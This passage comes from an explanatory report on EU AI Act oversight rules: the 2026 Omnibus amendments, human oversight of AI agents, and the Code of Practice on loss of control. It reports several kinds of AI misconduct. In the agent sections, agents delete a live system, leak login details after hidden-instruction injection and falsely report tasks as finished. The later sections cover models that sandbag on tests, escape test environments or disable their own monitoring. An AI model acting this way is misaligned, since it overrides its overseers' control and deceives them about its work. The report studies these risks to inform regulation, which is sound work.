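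The 2026 amendment makes another set of guidelines more useful for oversight. The Commission already had to explain how to apply Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. It must now also cover Article 26, so the guidelines could fill the gap on overseers' time and caseload. An employer could still dispute the Commission's view in court.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a controlled setting where a company develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with an authority. Every member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, may set up another for the systems it oversees. Authorities can use sandboxes to see how oversight works before a rule is fixed. Spain's guide to Article 14 came out of a pilot sandbox.

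### The first review of the high-risk list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. It can remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. Software that screens prospective tenants might qualify to be added, because it arguably belongs to the existing area of essential services. Adding a use outside all eight areas would require new legislation, however dangerous the use.

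The Commission must consider every year whether the list and the bans need changing. It published its first findings on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. It had consulted member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It found that almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and that about 30% deserved a closer look.

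The Commission left the high-risk list unchanged but marked several uses for monitoring, including tenant screening, debt collection, and chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support. It explained that a new use must pose a "demonstrable and comparable risk" to be added, so novelty and public concern are not enough. This standard guards against adding uses in a panic, but people may have to suffer harm before the Commission can demonstrate a risk, which is the late stage that Collingridge warned about.

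Many member states thought it was too early for changes, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and there was little experience to learn from. Postponing those rules also delays that experience, but the timetable in the European Commission's *Article 112* has not moved. The Commission must report on possible new areas by 2 August 2028, only eight months after the rules start to apply to Annex III. A review of the whole Act is due by August 2029 and an assessment of its enforcement by August 2031.

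The review found one clear gap. The existing bans on manipulation did not cover systems that create sexual deepfakes, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The Commission has no power to add a ban, but Parliament and the Council were already amending the Act and added one. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, which is quick by EU standards, but it depended on a suitable bill already being under negotiation.

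### Why Article 14 is harder to change

Article 97 lists the provisions under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. They include the conditions for exempting a system from the high-risk class, the content of technical documentation, and the thresholds for the most capable models, but not Article 14. If research showed that overseers need a minimum time for each case, the Commission could recommend that minimum in guidelines and a standard could include it, but only Parliament and the Council could add it to Article 14.

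There are good reasons to leave changes to Article 14 to lawmakers. The EU treaties allow delegated acts only for the non-essential elements of a law, and human oversight is an important part of the AI Act. A power to improve Article 14 quickly could also be used to weaken it. The drawback is that if the wording fits a new kind of system badly, providers and authorities have to work around it until lawmakers act.

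The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording unchanged but gave the Commission two ways to affect where it applies.

The first, in a new Article 2(13), concerns regulated products such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where it can limit the Act's requirements, potentially including Article 14, because the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The limits may not reduce the overall level of protection. Whether they do will depend on how one compares different safeguards, such as an override button on a scanner and a rule in medical device law about training the scanner's operators.

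The second concerns machinery, such as industrial robots. Article 14 will no longer apply directly to AI in these products. Instead, the Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 14 to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission will draft them within limits set by lawmakers. This may make it easier to tailor the oversight rule to robots, but Parliament and the Council will only have a right to object.

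### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

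The table shows the main dates before and after the amendment.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules, including transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
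| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The Commission argued for delay because standards and guidance were late, as were many of the national authorities that should enforce the rules, and this made compliance more costly than expected. It proposed that the Annex III rules apply six months after it confirmed that enough standards and other tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date instead.

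A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it also means the rules will start on 2 December 2027 even if the oversight standard is not ready, unless lawmakers delay them again. In the recitals, lawmakers call on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time to avoid this.

Delaying Article 14 was a choice, since harmonised standards are voluntary and the article could legally have applied without one. Large companies with compliance departments could probably have managed, but a small software company would have had to guess what "effectively overseen" means and risk a fine if it guessed wrong.

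In November 2025, before the Commission published its plans, EDRi and more than 120 other civil society organisations called the wider digital package, which also included the proposed changes to the GDPR, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Supporters could reply that most of the high-risk requirements survived and only their dates changed. However, a right that starts in December 2027 may not help someone who applies for a job earlier that year.

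The rules on older systems strengthen the critics' case. A high-risk system on the market before the new start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards. It also covers deployers, so the employer's duties towards the recruiter who oversees the tool would not apply either. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to another 16 months of products. Frequent software changes should limit the effect, though people will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

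The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty that matters for overseers. From February 2025, providers and deployers of any AI system had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to "support the development" of this knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The stricter rule for overseers in Article 26 still stands, but it will apply only when the other high-risk rules do.

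### Does neutral wording make rules last?

The argument for technology neutrality is that a law about effects stays relevant when the technique changes. Rules on sorting CVs that named the methods of 2021 might not have covered the language models that employers use now. A neutral law also avoids favouring one technique over another. One expert in the study by Ojanen and colleagues said that regulation should set out values for new technologies to meet, so that lawmakers do not have to predict those technologies.

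The main argument against general wording is that it is often vague. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued in 2006 that lawmakers should move away from specific technologies only as far as they can while still giving people enough legal certainty. By that test, Article 14 goes rather far, since providers must wait for a standard to learn what "commensurate" measures are.

Marco Almada, another legal scholar, argues that when a law requires developers to build a legal requirement into their software but leaves the method open, it gives them part of the lawmaker's job. For example, the company that sells the ranking tool decides whether a recruiter can reject an applicant with one click. Someone has to make that choice even if lawmakers stayed neutral about the technology, and it affects how carefully people check the results.

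Ojanen and colleagues put the question to experts in a *Policy Delphi*, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. They invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. They were mostly academics, EU policymakers and people from think tanks and NGOs.

In the second round, 18 respondents rated how important six factors were for keeping the AI Act flexible and future-proof, from 1 to 5, so each factor could score up to 90 in total. Sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities scored 80, and updating the Act through delegated and implementing acts scored 71. A technology-neutral definition and the risk-based approach each scored 65, standards 64 and sandboxes 61.

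The experts still gave neutral wording an average rating of 3.6, against 4.4 for resources. The order of the lower items means little, because one or two people could have reversed it, but the lead for resources is larger. The panel included hardly anyone from industry, and companies might well have given more weight to clear definitions or standards. The survey also measured opinions from before the Act applied, so it cannot show what makes a law last.

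Ojanen and colleagues cite a study of EU telecoms law by Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who found that the law's ability to cope with new technology depended more on lawmakers' continued commitment than on clever drafting. The history of the AI Act since 2024 fits this finding fairly well. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because the standards, guidance and authorities were not ready, not because the definition of AI had become outdated.

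The Omnibus partly fixes this. It gives the AI Office powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and fine companies. It also requires that the office receive "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU budget. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. A national authority will normally supervise a software company that builds its ranking tool on another firm's model, and each government decides how many inspectors its authority can afford.

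## Can people oversee AI agents under these rules?

People can probably oversee some AI agents well enough to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but seldom by checking every action. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as email or a calendar, without a person approving each step. Some researchers therefore want people to do much of the oversight before and after the agent acts. It is unclear whether this would legally count as effective oversight, and there is a serious argument that certain high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act.

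### Covered, but without instructions

The Act never mentions agents. But according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". For example, the bans on harmful manipulation apply to agents, as do the transparency rules if an agent talks to people.

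Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing what agents do with the definition of an AI system. The definition's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that never asks. Its mention of adaptiveness covers an agent that remembers earlier work or adjusts to feedback. The definition also mentions influencing an environment, which an agent does when it sends an email or changes a database.

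When an AI agent is built on another firm's model, the model's developer must follow the rules for general-purpose models, and the company that supplies the agent must follow the high-risk rules if they apply.

The Commission has not explained what any of this requires in practice. Its help desk page already gives the postponed dates for the high-risk rules, but still describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but the question was about the most advanced models, not how an employer should supervise an agent.

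Guidance on agents still seems some way off. At a meeting on 16 November, the AI Office presented topics it wants advice on from the Act's Advisory Forum, a body with commercial and non-commercial members. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members could choose to discuss either AI agents or AI companions.

### Which agents are high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so for most agents, whether it applies depends on the provider's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues classify common agents by what they do. A recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejections is high-risk. A customer service agent that answers questions and issues refunds is normally not high-risk unless it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. An agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if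 it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

Coding agents are not on the high-risk list either, although they can do a lot of damage. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) mentions an Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. Article 14 does not require anyone to be able to stop such an agent unless its provider intends it as a safety component of critical infrastructure or for another listed use.

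The Commission's draft guidelines would assess a group of linked agents as one system. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) sets out the software industry's objection that a company making a harmless component, such as a module for booking meetings, could face high-risk duties because another firm built it into a recruitment agent. BSA wants the final guidelines to follow Article 25 of the Act, which puts responsibility on the firm that changes a system's purpose.

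This worry is reasonable because the draft does not make clear who is responsible for a component. But the draft could still exempt procedural functions that can be separated from the high-risk system.

BSA also complains that the draft treats a general-purpose system, which would include an office agent that can do almost anything, as high-risk unless the provider prevents every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA says this is impossible. That complaint seems overstated. The European Commission wants providers to describe the limits on use clearly and consistently in all their materials, and not to advertise uses that their terms of service exclude. It does not ask them to make every excluded use technically impossible.

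### No single decision to review

Suppose the employer with 400 applications replaces its ranking tool with an agent. The agent reads the CVs, asks applicants questions by chat, offers interview times and sends rejections. If someone doesn't confirm a time within 24 hours, the agent treats them as no longer interested. An applicant who works night shifts sees the message too late and is dropped. The recruiter has no score or ranking to override, because the agent never assessed the applicant as unsuitable.

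*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a related problem with a "secretary agent" that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason: the slot is taken, it doesn't recognise the person, or the topic is minor.

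Over a week, however, most of the people the agent turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she could not have spotted it from any single refusal. Similarly, the agent may have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, yet end up sharing it far more widely than she would allow.

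An overseer who checks individual actions can miss such a pattern, and one who checks monthly statistics will find it only after the students have gone without supervision. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which is not limited to individual outputs. Baum and colleagues argue that for an agent, this should include unexpected behaviour over a long series of actions.

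Some tasks also have no single right answer. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. They argue that the Act's accuracy requirement does not suit such work because it assumes there is a standard for judging outputs correct or incorrect. An overseer may notice that the agent lost an application, but she cannot judge whether it gave too much weight to speed until someone sets a policy for balancing the three goals.

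### Sixty actions an hour

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour and an overseer needs two minutes to review each one properly. Each hour of the agent's work then takes two hours to check. If the agent ran day and night, its 1,440 daily actions would take 48 hours to check, which is a full eight-hour shift for six people.

If an agent takes *a* actions an hour and each action takes *m* minutes to review, every hour of agent work needs *a* × *m* / 60 hours of review. One reviewer falls behind when the result is above 1. At 60 actions an hour, a reviewer working without breaks has at most one minute for each action, and this drops to six seconds if the next version of the agent works ten times as fast.

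An overseer can save time by checking less or by checking faster. The table compares some options for the same agent, using made-up but plausible figures.

| What the overseer reviews | Reviews per hour of agent work | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, two minutes each | 60 | 2 hours | May take longer than doing the work by hand |
| Every action, ten seconds each | 60 | 10 minutes | She approves most actions without understanding them |
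| A random quarter, two minutes each | 15 | 30 minutes | Three quarters of the actions go unchecked |
| Only messages to outsiders, if there are six an hour | 6 | 12 minutes | Errors in internal steps may go unnoticed |

As with the 400 applications, random checks will miss most individual errors. The experts in *EduPanel* spotted 44% of the errors in what they reviewed. An overseer who did as well and checked a quarter of an agent's actions would catch about 11% of its errors.

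If the employer followed the advice of Spain's AI agency and had a person validate each action, it would need two full-time overseers during working hours. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that approving every action turns an agent's work back into a series of single decisions, which removes the employer's reason for buying the agent. This is a strong practical argument but not quite a legal one, because Article 14 does not guarantee that an agent will save labour. An employer that can supervise an agent properly only by redoing most of its work could decide not to use it.

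The last row of the table suggests a compromise. Twelve minutes an hour may be enough if the overseer reviews only the few actions that could do serious harm. But someone must decide beforehand which actions those are and make sure the agent waits for her review.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A stop button has to leave the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent that places orders or carries out transactions may not have a clearly defined safe state, because some of its actions are irreversible. It also acts so fast that stopping it in time may not be technically feasible.

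Stopping an agent halfway through a task can make things worse. Suppose the recruitment agent has to move ten interviews from Tuesday to Thursday. The recruiter presses "stop" after it has cancelled the Tuesday appointments but before it has offered new ones. The agent can do no more harm, but ten applicants now think they have lost their interviews.

Some mistakes are easier to repair than others. The employer can delete a faulty draft before it is sent. After a mistaken rejection, it can apologise and invite the applicant again, although she may have accepted another job by then. But it can't recover a deleted file if there is no backup, or make an outsider forget a confidential document.

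Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling agents depends on technical infrastructure such as automated logs and anomaly detection. This criticism is only partly fair, because Article 12 already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the product. A provider could give an agent a safe state it would otherwise lack by making it hold each outgoing message for half an hour, prepare a set of linked changes and carry them out together, or copy every file before deleting it.

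These measures also make the agent slower, and for some tasks a useful delay is not possible. Article 14 names none of them, so a provider might reasonably think that a stop button is enough. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the harmonised standards, which are still unfinished, to explain how providers can meet the oversight duty for autonomous agents. Nannini and colleagues cite an earlier report by The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, which predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

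### Behaviour that drifts after approval

A provider has to assess a high-risk system before releasing it, but an agent may behave differently six months later. It stores memories of past cases and adjusts to users' corrections, and another company may update the underlying model. If the recruiter often moves graduates of two local universities up the list, the agent may begin to favour applicants from those universities, even though nobody has changed the program or chosen this as a policy.

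Gardhouse and Oueslati think the Act's robustness requirement focuses too narrowly on technical redundancy, such as backup systems, and leaves out objectives that shift gradually or failures that appear only after long use. But if a system keeps learning, Article 15 also requires its provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later ones. This requirement fits the example of the two universities fairly well, if storing a recruiter's corrections counts as learning.

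The main legal question is when drift becomes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

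A provider could therefore document that its agent adapts to recruiters' corrections, set limits on that adaptation, and test the agent at those limits. Changes within the limits would probably count as planned. If the agent went beyond them and began to disadvantage applicants from another region, this could well count as a substantial modification. But the definition only helps if somebody notices the change, and drift may be too gradual to notice on any given day.

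Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This follows fairly directly from the definition, because a provider that can't trace how its agent has changed can't show that the changes stayed within what it assessed. No court or authority has confirmed their conclusion, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

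An agent that drifts could still comply if the drift is traceable, for example if the provider records every change to the agent's memory, repeats the same tests each month and can restore an earlier version. The provider could also prevent most drift by clearing the agent's memory after each task, but then the agent would not learn from its mistakes.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. This inventory would also help overseers. If the recruitment agent's inventory lists email, the calendar and the applicant database, and the agent starts collecting information from social media, the recruiter can see that something has changed without having to understand the model.

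### Setting the rules beforehand

Anticipatory oversight tries to address these difficulties by exercising control before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues compare it to ordinary delegation, in which a good manager agrees on goals and limits with an employee, lets them work without constant supervision, and assesses the results afterwards.

The comparison with a human assistant has limits. A human assistant learns many expectations from colleagues and professional training, and the manager can ask whether he sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that none of this is reliably available with an AI agent, so the group leader has to write her expectations down. Current models have learned a good deal about professional norms from human writing, and the secretary agent might well guess that supervisors care about their students. But it can't be expected to know how much this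 group leader cares about her students compared with journalists.

Oversight of the secretary agent has three phases, which the group leader repeats.

**Specification.** She writes what Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content:

- *Purposes*: keep her correspondence moving, and protect time for research.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: the agent may decline meetings but may not share unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
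- *Considerations*: she has a duty to mentor students, and this can outweigh a tidy calendar.
- *Escalation triggers*: the agent must ask her about anything unfamiliar or important, whenever it is too uncertain, and when its refusals begin to form a worrying pattern.

At runtime, the agent acts within the agenda without asking about each message. Training can make it responsive to her reasons, but training should not be the only thing that keeps it within the agenda. The provider can also build limits into the agent or impose them from outside. Nannini and colleagues similarly discuss restricting an agent's permissions outside the generative model. If the agent has no access to the manuscript folder, it cannot forward the files there, however good its reasons seem.

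**Inspection.** She later reviews what the agent did over many messages, finds that it mostly turned away students, and revises the agenda. She had never written down that students take priority over journalists, perhaps because she hadn't noticed she believed it. She might do some reviews at the end of the day and others every few months, or when her job changes.

This arrangement still includes reactive oversight. The escalation triggers determine when the agent must stop and wait for her, so she can spend her time on the few messages that need it.

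### When should the agent call a person?

Baum and colleagues leave the exact triggers to the person who sets the agenda. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, offered a more concrete threshold in its February 2026 guidance on AI agents. Under its "rule of 2", a person should be involved if an agent processes input from unvetted sources, has access to sensitive data or systems, and can also change things or communicate externally. An agent may do any two of these by itself, but the combination of all three is risky.

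The secretary agent does all three, since it reads emails from anyone, has access to unpublished work and sends replies. So does the recruitment agent, which reads CVs from strangers, holds personal data and writes to applicants. Their users could involve a person or remove one of the three powers. The secretary agent would be within the limit if it only drafted replies and the group leader sent them.

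The rule is easy to apply because it depends on what an agent can do, so nobody has to estimate how likely the agent is to make a mistake. It mainly addresses security, particularly the danger that an agent will follow instructions someone has hidden in a document or web page. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe one such incident, in which an agent gave away its user's login details.

The rule is less suitable as a general test for oversight under Article 14. The original ranking tool reads CVs and holds personal data but contacts nobody, so it would pass even if it ranked women lower than equally qualified men. The rule also sets few requirements for how well the person must check. If the recruiter has to approve 60 actions an hour, she is involved but may not be exercising much control.

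### Does this satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, and match its technical conditions to the abilities overseers must have. *Inspectability* means a person can compare the agent's record with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. *Articulability* means she can express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, not only as a rigid list. For example, the agent may decline unsolicited media requests unless the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. *Modifiability* means her revisions take effect quickly and reliably, without retraining the whole model.

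| Ability in Article 14(4) | Matching condition | Example from the secretary agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Inspectability | A weekly summary shows whom the agent turned away |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None given | None given |
| (c) Interpret its output | Articulability | A refusal comes with the reason from the agenda that led to it |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse its output | Modifiability, with hand-offs to a person | She answers a flagged request herself and changes the rule |
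| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Modifiability, with outside limits on the agent | The agent stops sending messages when it reaches a limit |

This setup fits the requirements for monitoring and interpretation well, but fits those for overriding and stopping less well. Changing the agenda affects the agent's next actions but does not reverse its last one. The group leader can override a refusal "in any particular situation" only if the agent flagged it in time or the refusal is still reversible. The argument that the setup complies therefore depends largely on whether the escalation triggers flag the right actions.

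The missing entry for automation bias also matters because the agent may supply the summary and reasons that a group leader reads when she inspects its work, and both could sound convincing even when it has behaved badly. In the experiments with agents described earlier, a better display of an agent's work made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. After ten reassuring weekly summaries, she may not read the eleventh very critically.

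The secretary agent would probably not be high-risk, since managing someone's correspondence isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. Baum and colleagues apply their argument to high-risk agents, but a recruitment agent differs from the secretary agent in ways that affect the argument.

### How it can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four types of failure. For a recruitment agent, they might look like this:

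- **Specification failure.** The employer forgets to say that career breaks should not count against applicants. The employer has to answer for this.
- **Translation failure.** The employer includes the rule, but the software turns "do not penalise career breaks" into an instruction that covers only parental leave. This is the provider's responsibility.
- **Compliance failure.** The software represents the rule correctly, but the agent doesn't follow it. Again, the provider has to answer.
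- **Inspection failure.** Nobody compares the agent's work with the rules. The person in charge is responsible if she skipped the review, and the provider is responsible if it supplied records that nobody could read.

The types are useful because they need different fixes. Rewriting the agenda won't help if the agent ignores it, and a better model won't help if the employer left out an important rule. The types may be hard to tell apart in practice. When the agent marks down an applicant who took two years off to care for her father, the employer may say its rule obviously covered her, and the provider may say it didn't.

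Some harm may occur without any of these failures. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the agenda must still explain to the people affected what happened, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. They call this duty *strict moral answerability*. It does not by itself make her blameworthy or liable to pay compensation.

The evidence on compliance is discouraging. Baum and colleagues cite a study of agents in live use that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished a task when they had not. False reports also undermine inspection if overseers rely on them, so overseers would need records directly from the email system or database the agent used.

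Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents do not seem to meet their conditions in any demanding sense. If effective oversight of high-risk agents requires those conditions, organisations should postpone using such agents until the conditions can be met. This resembles the conclusion about untraceable drift, but it is a moral judgment. Baum and colleagues leave open whether using the agents anyway would also breach Article 14, because what the article requires depends on the case.

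### An illusion of control

An employer that adopts anticipatory oversight will produce a lot of paperwork, including an agenda, inspection records and a history of revisions, but it could do so without influencing the agent much. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger and do not claim to remove it. They argue that their conditions make an illusion of control easier to identify, because a real agenda contains reasons, inspectors doing a real inspection look for patterns, and someone has to answer for the results.

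An outsider can identify the illusion only if the records show whether a person was able to intervene. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a plain log of actions cannot show this. Suppose the log shows that the recruitment agent sent a rejection at 14:03:07 and had permission to do so. An inspector would also need to know who had the authority to stop the message and when that person could have done so. If the system notified the recruiter at 14:03:05, she had two seconds to stop it.

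Janssen claims more generally that a record must identify events in terms that matter legally and show how they relate to each other. If a log lacks this information, protecting it against tampering or recording more events of the same kind doesn't help. Even a well-designed record may be incomplete or false. Janssen's argument rests on logic and has not been tested in practice. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts different kinds of records and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but has no results yet.

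Nobody seems to have measured whether anticipatory oversight prevents more harm than checking actions as they happen. Baum and colleagues list several open questions, including how much agent activity people can inspect before they lose vigilance. They insist that the person in charge needs time and attention to inspect it, and Article 14 guarantees neither. An employer that gave a recruiter one afternoon for 400 applications may not give her much longer to check the work of an agent that processed them in an hour.

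### Who writes the agenda?

Article 14 imposes duties on the provider, but the provider of a secretary agent can't know how its customer ranks students and journalists. Baum and colleagues therefore assume that the deployer normally writes the agenda, and they suggest that writing it could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26. The provider would still have to design an agent that can follow an agenda and keep usable records, and it might also supply a default agenda.

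Default settings could matter a great deal. A small employer that buys a recruitment agent may never change them. The provider would then, in effect, decide which applicants a person looks at, even though the law makes the employer responsible for choosing the overseer.

An employer that does write its own agenda faces a different risk. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. Under the definition in Article 3(23), it probably would not if the provider had foreseen such settings and assessed the system with them in mind. The employer would be in a weaker position if the provider had assessed the agent as one that calls a recruiter before rejecting people, and the employer told it to reject them without doing so.

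Their account also assumes that a single person sets the rules, uses the agent and inspects the results. It expressly leaves out agents that negotiate with each other and cases where several people share control or an institution is in charge. Most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. At the employer, a manager might write the agenda, a recruiter might receive the escalations and a compliance officer might read the logs. If the recruiter keeps getting escalations that a better rule would have prevented, she needs a way to get the manager to change the rule.

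The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. These could settle when an employer's instructions turn the employer into a provider. The guidelines would be more useful for agents if they also covered who must write the escalation conditions and who must check that those conditions work.

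## How does the EU keep general-purpose models under human control?

The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the models' risks, but it does not require anyone to oversee each use. Article 14 of the AI Act covers the tool that ranks 400 job applications because the tool is a high-risk system, but the language model inside it falls under a separate chapter. The model's developer may supply the same model to thousands of other products and never see the job applications.

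The European Commission gained the power to enforce that chapter on 2 August 2026. In the weeks before, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Commission has been questioning both companies, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model still in testing.

### Which models pose systemic risk

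All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as giving information to companies that build on the model and publishing a summary of its training content. The Act adds stricter duties for models with *systemic risk*. This risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The impact may come from the model's wide reach or from harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights.

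Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The usual one depends on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. A machine that does a billion billion calculations a second would take about 116 days to do that many.

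The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A model trained with less computing power may be more dangerous if it can work alone for a day with a browser, an email account and a code editor. The European Commission can take this into account when it designates models. According to its help desk for the Act, a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". However, the Commission has to decide on each model separately, and it may not know much about unreleased models.

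### From Article 55 to a code of practice

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
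- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not mention human overseers or loss of control, but the non-binding Recital 110 refers to unintended problems of control and to models that copy themselves. The details are in the *safety and security* chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission.

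Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Signing does not conclusively prove that a company complies.

### How the Code treats loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, it is one of four risks that need particular attention under the Code. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

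Suppose a company is about to release a model that can write and run code by itself for a day. The company must assess loss of control even if the danger seems remote, because it is one of four risks that companies must always assess. It has to develop scenarios, such as the model copying itself to an outside server during a long coding task. It must also consider the software and computing power that customers will give the model, as far as it can foresee them.

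The company then tests the model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as reach the internet). Some of this testing must be open-ended, so that testers may find behaviour they did not think to look for. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. However, a model may detect that it is being tested and perform badly on purpose, which the Code's glossary gives as an example of deception.

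Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. One tier might cover models that can work unsupervised for a day, and a higher one models that can switch off their own monitoring. The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

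If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, giving access only to vetted users at first, providing ways to identify AI agents, and defending against a model that can undermine its other safeguards. If necessary, the company must hold back the model or withdraw it from the market.

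The main weakness of this process is that the company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to justify its decision to the AI Office but does not need a licence. It must send the office a report on the model by the time of release, and the office may let it send the full version up to 15 business days later. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

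The Code provides some outside checks. After release, companies must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning it produces. If no outside evaluator took part in the earlier tests, the company must justify this in its report.

The timing of the full assessment is another weakness. A company must complete it before releasing a model, but during development it can use lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when the model has used a certain amount of computing power or gains new tools. An agent with internet access could do serious harm before its developer has completed the full assessment.

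### Reporting serious incidents

The Code sets deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The deadlines also apply if the company has good reason to suspect that the model led to the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
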